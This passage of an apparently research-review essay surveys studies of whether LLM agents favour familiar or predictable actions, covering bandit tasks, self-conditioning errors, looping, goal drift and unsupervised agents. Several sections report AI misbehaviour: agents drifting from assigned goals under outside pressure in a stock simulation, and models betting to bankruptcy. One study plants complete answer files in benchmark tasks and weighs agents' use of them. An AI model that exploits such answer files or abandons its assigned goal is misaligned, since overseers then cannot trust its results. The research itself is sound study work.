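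More recent models also settle on one option early, at least when they can't reason first. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, each of which yielded gold a quarter of the time. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds and had to answer with a single letter. At temperature 0, the models made at least 80% of their visits to one planet in 90% to 97% of games, depending on the model. People in an earlier study had split their choices about evenly. The models nearly always went to Planet X first, and after finding no gold on a visit, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

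Sticking to one planet can't make the gold easier to predict, because the odds are the same whichever planet the model picks, with an average surprisal of 0.81 bits per visit. Only the model's own next letter becomes more predictable. This fits passive narrowing, in which a small initial lean toward X or the effect of an early win grows as the model reads its own record. It is not evidence that the model actively seeks predictability.

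Wang, Ward and Zhang explain the rigidity as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice. In their statistical model, each planet has a value V that starts at zero and moves toward each new reward, and the chance of choosing Y is

1 / (1 + exp(−τ[V(Y) − V(X)])).

The paper capped τ, which measures how consistently the agent chooses the higher-valued option, at 5, and nearly all the fitted τs were at the cap. If rewards count as 0 or 1, as the reported totals suggest, a planet the model visits often will have a value of about 0.25 and one it has never visited will have a value of 0. Even with τ at 5, an agent would leave the familiar planet 22% of the time, far more often than the real models did. Slow learning and consistent choice are therefore probably not enough to explain the behaviour. A separate term for repeating the last action, like the one Abels and colleagues used,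 might fit better, and the paper proposes adding one.

### Frequency bias and greediness

An agent that keeps pressing the same button may be copying its own history or seeking reward. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. With ten buttons, 50 steps and written reasoning, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

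Schmied and colleagues use "greediness" to mean an agent's tendency to choose the best of the few options it has tried. If the first three of ten buttons give rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a greedy agent keeps pressing the third, although one of the seven it hasn't tried might give more. Frequency bias is the tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the context, regardless of its reward.

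The researchers measured frequency bias by writing histories of random button presses and repeating the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model 14% of the time. As the repetitions increased, the small model became more certain of its next action and the large one less certain. The small model's behaviour resembles the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues found with repeated sentences, though here the repeated text is an action. The large model mostly chose a button with a better record over the familiar one, which makes a strong pull toward the familiar unlikely in its case.

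Greediness can still look like predictability seeking, because an agent knows more about the payoffs of buttons it has tried. The two can be told apart because a greedy agent would switch to a less predictable button if it expected a higher payoff.

| Tendency | What the agent repeats | What would make it switch |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias | The most common action in its context | A history in which another action is more common |
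| Greediness | The best-paid action it has tried | A higher average payoff from another action it has tried |
| Predictability seeking | The action with the most predictable results | More varied results for the same average payoff |

The bandit experiments test the first two rows but not the third, because they never make one button's results more varied while keeping its average payoff the same.

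### Knowing the better option and not taking it

A greedy agent might not know that exploring is worthwhile. To test this, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion model to use a standard method called upper confidence bound, or UCB. In a common version, each option's score is its average payoff plus a bonus for having few tries,

Q + C √(ln t / N),

where Q is the average payoff, N the number of times the agent has tried the option, t the number of choices so far and C a constant. Suppose C is 0.5 and the agent has made 20 choices. An option it tried 16 times, with an average of 0.6, scores 0.82. One it tried four times, with an average of 0.5, scores 0.93 and is the better choice. An option it has never tried has an unlimited bonus, so UCB tries everything at least once.

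The model wrote out the method, calculated the scores and identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was right, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases, it made the "greedy" choice, pressing the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, although it had worked out that it should try a new one. The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

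Of all the bandit results, this one looks most like a pull toward the familiar. Pipis and colleagues' explanation of loops doesn't cover it, because their model fell back on an easy step when it couldn't tell which step was right, and here the model could tell. But the old button also had the highest known payoff, so the model may have been pursuing reward short-sightedly. When the researchers had an agent try every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to matching UCB. It could choose well among buttons it had tried, but it was hard to get it to try them.

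### What training on rewards does to exploration

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and choices. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above where it started. In histories with at most ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still strongly favored that action when there were many repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button it tried raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. These results suggest that a model's preference for familiar actions is easy to change.

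*When Greedy Wins* (September 2025) seems to point the other way. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Some learned by imitating UCB and others by reinforcement learning. The trained agents did about as well on average as standard algorithms, even in games six times longer than those they trained on. But they were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring too early and lose badly as a result. Some agents rewarded for copying UCB outperformed it by being greedier.

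The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Schmied and colleagues counted a button as explored if the agent had pressed it once. An agent can press all ten buttons and then drop the best one for good after a single unlucky result. This can be hard to see in average scores. Suppose one agent loses 5 points to exploration in every game, and another loses 1 point in 90% of games and 30 points in the rest. The second has the better average (3.9 points lost), although it loses six times as much as the first in 10% of games.

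The length of the game also affects how much exploration the reward encourages. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by trying a new option and has a 10% chance of finding one that earns 0.2 points more on every later step. The expected gain is 0.02 points per remaining step, so trying is worthwhile only if more than 50 steps remain. An agent trained on 50-step games would learn never to try, and in a 300-step game it would miss 250 worthwhile chances. Its preference for familiar options would come from the reward and the short games, and training on longer games could remove it.

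### Solutions left in plain sight

A bandit problem lists the unfamiliar options, but an agent on a real task may come across something useful it wasn't looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions in three sets of agent tasks. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line jobs, SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, and AppWorld has everyday chores such as managing email and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

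| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned. A run counts as having "used" the solution if any command named it, even one that only opened the file. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. Ignoring the solution led the model to complete fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it completed 56% of tasks with the file present, and 82% when prompted to find and run the file.

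Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as recognising and investigating relevant but unexpected observations. Having more tools made agents less likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench, giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor as well as the command line reduced its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. It still encountered the file in almost every run, and it completed more tasks overall. The researchers suggest that an agent with only a command line has to look around before it can do anything, while one with an editor goes straight to editing.

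gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs with a low reasoning budget, 28% with a medium one and 37% with a high one. On AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every budget. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, so overly cautious sampling alone doesn't explain why the agents ignored the file.

Training on a narrow set of tasks had a smaller effect in the other direction. Command A Reasoning used the planted AppWorld solution in 3.7% of runs after fine-tuning on AppWorld tasks, compared with 6.3% after fine-tuning on broader command-line tasks. The narrow version solved more tasks on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but slightly fewer when it had ten attempts, having become better at one approach but less likely to find others. Three kinds of fine-tuning meant to make agents notice useful surprises, including one that removed files and restored them midway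 through a task, did not work.

### Inattention or reluctance to cheat

The agents may have had a good reason to leave the solution alone. A student who finds the answer key during an exam shouldn't use it, and developers train assistants to be honest. To check, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read each agent's reasoning in the three turns after it saw a solution it went on to ignore. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and tasks. For every combination of model and tasks, the agent's reasoning left out the solution entirely in at least half the cases, and for some combinations it did so in almost all of them.

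That points toward inattention, but the five categories GLM-4.7 could choose from didn't include a belief that using the solution would be cheating. GLM-4.7 might have put an agent with that belief under "prefers its own approach" or "mentions the solution but makes no plan to use it". The second category held 45% of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench. An agent may also have a reason that it doesn't write down.

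When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so 95% of the time. It was therefore able to use the solution, but the instruction both drew attention to the file and gave permission to use it, so this result can't separate the two effects. In a milder test, the program sent the agent a message when it first saw the file, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. Its use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. The message gave no explicit permission, so inattention probably explains at least part of the agent's failure to use the solution.

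The most puzzling result came from renaming the file README.md, a name that agents often see and routinely open. Its use on Terminal-Bench was 37.5%, almost the same as before. If agents had been avoiding the file because they were reluctant to cheat or because it was unfamiliar, the new name should have raised the rate. The word "solution" may attract an agent in some runs and deter it in others, so that removing the word has no net effect. A simpler explanation is that the agent has a plan and mostly ignores anything the plan doesn't call for.

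The experiment can't settle the matter because the planted information was both unexpected and arguably off limits. A follow-up could vary the two separately. For example, the researchers could leave an unexpected note with the correct address of a server the agent needs, since using it clearly wouldn't be cheating. They could also tell the agent that it may use anything it finds, without mentioning a solution. If the agent used the note but still left the solution alone, the likely reason would be reluctance to cheat. If it ignored both, the likely reason would be inattention. It would also help to test the leading closed models, which the study left out.

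Even if inattention is the whole explanation, that wouldn't show that agents seek predictable states. An agent that ignores the file has already seen the surprising text, so it avoids no surprise by moving on. An agent that wanted predictable input would also have reason to use a complete solution, because it could run the solution and expect to succeed, which would make the rest of the task easier to predict. The study does show that agents tend to follow routines, and that more tools or narrower training can strengthen this tendency.

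### Varying predictability while reward stays the same

No published experiment seems to change only how predictable an outcome is while keeping its reward fixed. The closest is *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which tested six small or older models. In each round of one game, a model could either stop and keep its money or choose one of three gambles that lose money on average. The gambles with the lowest and highest variance had the same expected loss. With plain instructions, the models strongly preferred the lowest-variance gamble. When the prompt asked them to set their own goals, the highest-variance gamble's share of choices rose from 26–32% to 38–42%.

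The preference for steady payoffs therefore depended partly on the prompt. The models may also have been avoiding large losses rather than unpredictability, because variance and surprisal are different quantities. A coin toss for $1 and one for $1,000 both have one bit of surprisal, but the second has a million times the variance. A payoff drawn from 16 equally likely amounts has four bits, and an experimenter can choose the amounts so that their mean and variance match those of a coin toss. Offering a model a choice between that gamble and the coin toss would test predictability alone.

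The option to stop is more revealing because stopping is both the most predictable choice and the best one on average. An agent drawn to predictable outcomes should therefore stop at once. In a slot-machine version of the game, when models could choose how much to bet, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model. With a fixed stake of $70, Llama 3.1 8B usually quit after its first loss. When it could set a new stake every round, it played for about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. A model told that it is playing a slot machine may assume that its task is to keep playing. Still, any pull these models had toward predictable outcomes was much weaker than their tendency to keep betting.

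A task with four decks of cards gives another hint. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models found the two profitable decks sooner than people did, and then chose more consistently. The models also reacted more strongly to how often a deck imposed penalties, while people divided their choices more evenly between the two good decks. In the standard version of this task, those decks have the same average payoff, but about half the cards in one carry a penalty, compared with one in ten in the other. Whether a card carries a penalty has an average surprisal of about one bit in the first deck and 0.47 bits in the second. Favouring the second deck could therefore reflect either a preference for predictability or a dislike of frequent losses.

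Asking a model to take on a different personality can reverse whether it prefers familiar or unfamiliar options. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compares two contrasting personality settings, T and F, in four models. When choosing between machines, Llama 3.2 3B picked the one with fewer previous observations 84.2% of the time under T and 31.3% of the time under F. The other three models also picked the less-observed machine more often under T. In three of the four models, T also led to more choices of steadier payoffs than F did. A model's preference for predictable payoffs can therefore strengthen while its preference for familiar options weakens, so researchers shouldn't treat one as a measure of the other. Such large changes are also more consistent with models acting out a character, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, than with a fixed preference left by prediction training.

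Amayuelas and colleagues propose a direct test of curiosity but don't run it. Among actions of similar value to the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative ones. An agent that actively seeks predictability should prefer the less informative ones, so the same test could detect either tendency. The experimenter would have to separate information from noise.

Adding a third tool to the earlier test, which offered a constant tool and a varied one, would distinguish curiosity from a preference for surprise or predictability. The varied tool would return random text, and the new one would follow a pattern that takes about ten calls to learn. A curious agent should use the patterned tool until it has learned the pattern. An agent that seeks surprise for its own sake should keep using the random tool, and one that seeks predictability should keep using the constant tool. The order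 of the tools would have to change from run to run, because an agent that sticks with the first option it sees, as models did with Planet X, could otherwise be mistaken for any of the three.

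## Long tasks and the weight of an agent's own history

Choice tests tend to be short, but an agent on a long task may reread hundreds of its own earlier actions before it takes the next one. If it tends to continue whatever it reads, those actions could keep it following an old plan or repeating an old mistake. Researchers have tested this by editing agents' histories and measuring what the agents do next. The edits often have a large effect, but they don't always make an agent more repetitive or easier to predict.

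### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Agents can fail at long tasks because they plan badly, lack knowledge, or make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied only these execution mistakes, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up that word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

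If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing H steps without an error falls to one half when

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

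The longer context alone might have caused this decline. To check, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

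The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, which were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to favor the right answer over a likely continuation, or the models may have worked through each turn afresh because the program deleted their earlier reasoning. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not prevent the effect.

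Showing Gemma 3 only its most recent turns also helped it continue the task for longer. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total from its history. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

Something similar may happen in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in text) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for notes about agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but such notes could also describe an agent that didn't know how to do the task.

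### Why a bad record leads to a bad next entry

A model that predicts text well should expect more errors after seeing some. Suppose 95% of ledgers come from careful clerks, who get 1% of entries wrong, and 5% come from careless clerks, who get 40% wrong. Before reading a ledger, a perfect predictor gives the next entry about a 3% chance of being wrong. After ten correct entries, the chance is 1%. After ten entries with three errors, the clerk is almost certainly careless and the chance is 40%. If a model continues the ledger by sampling from these probabilities, it will make errors at the same rates, even if it could have added correctly.

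This doesn't require a preference for predictable text, and here it makes the text less predictable. The entropy over whether the next entry is right or wrong is 0.08 bits after the clean record and 0.97 bits after the bad one. A wrong total could also be any of many numbers, which adds to the uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure surprisal, so we don't know whether their models' outputs became easier or harder to predict as accuracy fell.

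### A wrong count that persists

A mistake can also persist in a perfectly regular form. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and had it answer without reasoning. For each record, the model had to give the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval separately scored counting, duplicate recognition and the local work on each record (the code and the sum).

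The model never miscounted in 20 runs, but it got worse at recognising duplicates. It wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second half. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in the local work stayed below 1% of steps. An overall accuracy score would not have shown this difference.

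Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in every run. A single reminder was less reliable. In a related test with the irrelevant text, the single reminder came after the first miscount in 15 runs, and the model never returned to the true count in five of those.

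The model kept adding one to the previous number in its own record until it had a better source. This is a sensible way to count, and the task required it. Most of these later steps would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' scoring. The true and false counts are equally regular sequences, so a preference for regularity would not favor the false one.

### Copying a failed call

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested how much agents copy the wording of their own history, using six small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters). Each context ended with a failed tool call and its error message. Gumaan compared the probability of that exact call before and after the failure appeared in the context.

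The failure made the models more likely to make the same call. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. Under greedy decoding, the models reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement preserved most of the increase, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the call's wording. This is the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues found with repeated sentences, but here it occurs despite an error message showing that the call doesn't work.

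Telling the models not to repeat the failed call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt gave the worst results when the models acted freely, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats. This restored the context in which the model had chosen the call, so it tended to choose the same call again.

These models are far smaller than those that run most agents, and the copying effect weakened with size. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* found that frequency bias in bandit problems also weakened with size. In a survival game described in *ASIWorld* (2026), stronger agents promptly revised a script after the game rejected a command, while weaker ones often retried until something worked.

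### Goal drift

An agent can also lose its goal over a long task. In Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent manages a simulated stock portfolio and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise the companies' carbon emissions. Each stock serves only one of these goals. The agent then receives emails and news articles pushing it toward the other goal.

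Drift depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted almost completely, scoring above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It drifted far less when the prompt called profit the model's "one and only goal".

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, or about 90,000 tokens, and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, and Arike and colleagues describe its adherence as nearly perfect beyond 100,000 tokens. But it was slow to sell the stocks left over from the profit phase, and its drift score for failing to sell them reached 0.72 in the hardest setting. The other three models generally drifted more than Claude did, and they drifted further when the profit phase was longer.

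Arike and colleagues changed the agent's history in several ways to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length mostly removed the drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. Emptying the context but keeping the portfolio also stopped drift from growing with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings, but they call this test only suggestive because most of its correlations were not statistically significant. They conclude that the main cause is pattern matching, which grows stronger as the context fills with examples.

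The same habit can keep an agent working toward its original goal. An agent that starts by buying low-emission stocks and keeps acting as it has before will ignore emails that urge it to chase profit. The habit causes problems when the task requires the agent to change its behavior.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Later models rarely drift by themselves in this simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except the old GPT-4o mini. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

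The newer models were following a record that another model had written, so familiarity with their own prose can't explain the result. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued to pursue profit. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The researchers made the change at the top of the context without announcing it, so some models may have missed it.

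Reasoning gave less protection here than in the running-total task. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, the reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but often failed to act on it fully. Many models bought the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, nearly all the models recovered from the inherited drift.

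Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departures from a user's instructions stabilised over long conversations, and that reminders of the goal made them stabilise at a lower level. A steady pull toward more predictable behaviour would not obviously produce such a plateau. The stock simulation also doesn't seem to make one goal's results easier to predict than the other's, so an agent gains no predictability by keeping its old goal.

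### Pokémon and other long runs

The best-known report of an agent repeating its past actions involves Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected to the video game *Pokémon Blue*. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

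Zhang's agent had long fixations even though the program already contained several safeguards against repetition. The program instructed the agent to explore, and its map recorded how often the agent had visited each square. It replaced the list of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the agent's play.

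The agent once fixated on finding tea for a thirsty guard and spent many hours looking for it. Later remakes of the game have a tea item, but the original doesn't. *Gemini 2.5* describes "context poisoning", in which false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo. The false belief about tea came from training, and the agent's notes could then preserve it. In the second run, Zhang instructed the agent to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game, and it avoided several such errors.

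Repetition is sometimes the right way to play. After losing to one opponent, the agent spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon and won the rematch. But when a bug trapped it on a road, it made failed attempts to leave for four hours before it thought of flying to a town it had visited. A count of repeated actions therefore would not show how often the agent was stuck. Nobody reran the same situations with a shorter context.

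Other work confirms that long runs go wrong but doesn't establish why. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business by Backlund and Petersson, in which even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. They also note that models differed a great deal. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues that lists step repetition as one kind of failure. An agent can repeat a step either because it copies its record or because it has forgotten the step.

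### When a shorter history causes more loops

Forgetting is a major cause of looping. Chen and colleagues count a loop when an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, which require many tool calls.

| What the agent keeps of its history | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Everything | 29.0% |
| A summary of older steps once the history passes 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
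| A summary of older steps once the history passes 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Only the latest part, up to 4,096 tokens | 65.3% |

A shorter history should have reduced loops if copying were their main cause. Loops also increased in three Gemini models, nearly tripling in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But for those models, Chen and colleagues compared all full-history runs with only the summary runs that were long enough to trigger a summary. Longer runs have more chances to loop, so this selection may explain part of the increase.

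*T1* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent being trained to use a command line. A mistake in the settings caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, which left the agent with only a fragment of its history. The agent repeated work it had finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Loss of information doesn't explain every loop. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. With summaries, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word in about a quarter of runs. Adding a list of past actions to the summaries didn't help much.

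Training on the agent's own loops was much better at reducing them. Chen and colleagues used each repeated call as a bad example and the agent's next new action as a good one. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to under 5. But the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, which suggests that many of the loops occurred because the agent couldn't work out how to proceed. With Qwen3-32B, the same method reduced loops and raised the share of tasks completed from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops had probably kept that model from completing some tasks.

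### Correcting the record without correcting the world

In Sinha and colleagues' task, the total exists only in the text, so correcting the history is enough. Most agents also leave mistakes in files and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents after they had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured what share of the next few values were right at the end.

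When a note identified the error and gave the correct value, the score was 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. In another version, the researchers edited the history to show the agent entering the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place. The score was 44%, compared with 50% with the original history. A model that mainly copied values from its context should have done better with the correct one in its history, but these models apparently acted as if the work was already done. Most runs reached their 24-step limit, so some of the difference may be in how quickly the models worked.

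In a second experiment, an agent had just changed a database, and the researchers varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the history reported success. When the change was missing, a report of success lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, the same report raised the share from 38% to 49%. The models used their history as evidence about the state of the database, which is different from continuing a pattern in its wording.

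A history that includes errors can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. Some of that gap may exist because agents are better at fixing certain kinds of error. Still, deleting every failure from the history would also delete the examples of how the agent recovered.

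### Repeating a call when the result is known

One of Chen and colleagues' tests bears directly on whether agents actively seek predictability. For 300 histories, they sampled Qwen3-8B's next action with and without the record of its latest call and the result. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when it was removed.

The agent repeated the call about fifteen times as often when the earlier result was no longer in its context, which is the opposite of what an agent drawn to predictable observations should do. While the result is in context, repeating the call is likely to return text the agent can predict almost perfectly. Once the result is gone, the returned text is harder to predict.

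The comparison isn't a clean test of preference, because removing the record also makes the call useful again. An agent might slightly prefer known results but care much more about the task. To test for preference separately, researchers could give an agent spare steps after it finishes its work and offer two calls irrelevant to the task, one whose result is already in its context and one it has never made. If the agent still preferred the known result after researchers changed the tools' names and order, neither forgetting nor usefulness would easily explain it. Copying still could, so the record would have to describe the earlier call without quoting it, as in Gumaan's experiment.

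## Agents left free to act in open environments

Agents with no assigned task are a good place to look for active predictability seeking, because no outside goal competes with the preference. Since 2025, researchers have watched such agents work alone, share a chat server and post on a social network with thousands of others. The agents often repeated themselves, but they differed greatly from one another, and much of their behavior followed from their instructions and memory.

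### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop with memory and no task. The system prompt told each model it could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the program restarted it with that note and its full history. The model could also store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the 18 runs fell into three patterns.

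| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project run, o3 did not drift into repetition. It started with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repelling scent, wrote code for it, and found four bugs without being able to run the code. The program also sent a warning whenever an agent's reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, which rarely happened. But the runs were short, at ten cycles, and the agents were not entirely free of instructions, because the prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration".

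Three models each showed a single pattern in all their runs. If each run's pattern were random, with the overall frequencies in the table, the chance of three or more models doing this would be about 3%. Low temperatures (0 to 0.2, where reported) probably made repeated runs more alike, though Grok 4 ran at temperature 0 and still showed all three patterns. As with self-talk, behavior depended more on which model was running than on any state common to all models.

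In one Gemini run, the agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. When the cycle began, it read its notes about itself instead. It called this a "fascinating result" and decided to predict only the broad type of action next time. A broad category is never harder to predict than one action within it. For example, if the agent has a 30% chance of reading its notes and a 40% chance of taking some other memory action, reading the notes has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, while the category of memory actions has a surprisal of 0.51 bits.

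The agent could have made its forecast come true by sending the message. Instead, it changed the forecast to fit its behaviour, which is mild evidence against the strong claim. But this is only one run, and a model's written forecast may not match the probabilities it assigns to its next action.

### Agents that set their own tasks

Repetition was more obvious in a smaller model. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) had Qwen3-4B propose a task, solve it by writing and running code, and save a summary to a file. Between runs, the program cleared the agent's message history but kept any files it had written. The paper describes the results but gives no counts.

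Over several unsupervised runs, the agent built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the agent's choices to how often such exercises appear in the training data. This resembles mode collapse, but in the choice of tasks instead of the wording of answers. It supports the claim that models produce typical output, but is much weaker evidence about whether the agent liked what happened after it chose.

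The agent also repeatedly set itself the same task, often because it had not recorded that it had finished. Sometimes it saved the result but not the task. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise looped more when they lost part of their history. If the agent repeated tasks because it preferred familiar ones, a better record of past tasks should not have made its choices more varied.

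The prompt also had a strong effect. The agent explored its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. As with the repeated tool calls, it may have been recovering text it had lost, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent provided it in the next run, but it didn't save the request and the effect soon disappeared.

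### Six agents over twelve weeks

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access, long-term memory and a limited budget. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used Gemma 4 26B, which ran locally. The agents talked to one another and to the researchers on Discord, a chat service. A scheduler woke them at intervals, which they could later change.

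At first the agents did little on Discord except react. In late April, the researchers removed default instructions that called the agent a personal assistant, told it not to pursue goals of its own and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. The new prompt called it "artificial life, living in the real world". Activity the agents started themselves then rose steeply and came to dominate. The researchers made other changes during the run, so they can't attribute all of the rise to the prompt, but the early passivity clearly wasn't a fixed property of the models.

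Masumori and colleagues count a message as spontaneous if no one else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as a reaction otherwise. On a quieter server, more messages therefore count as spontaneous even if the agents behave as before. If others' messages arrive at random, a message has a 5% chance of counting as spontaneous when they arrive at 12 an hour, and a 61% chance when they arrive at two an hour. This rule may partly explain why the share of spontaneous messages stayed high after a daily spending cap reduced traffic.

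The agents also became easier to tell apart. The researchers converted each piece of self-directed output into an embedding and calculated a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

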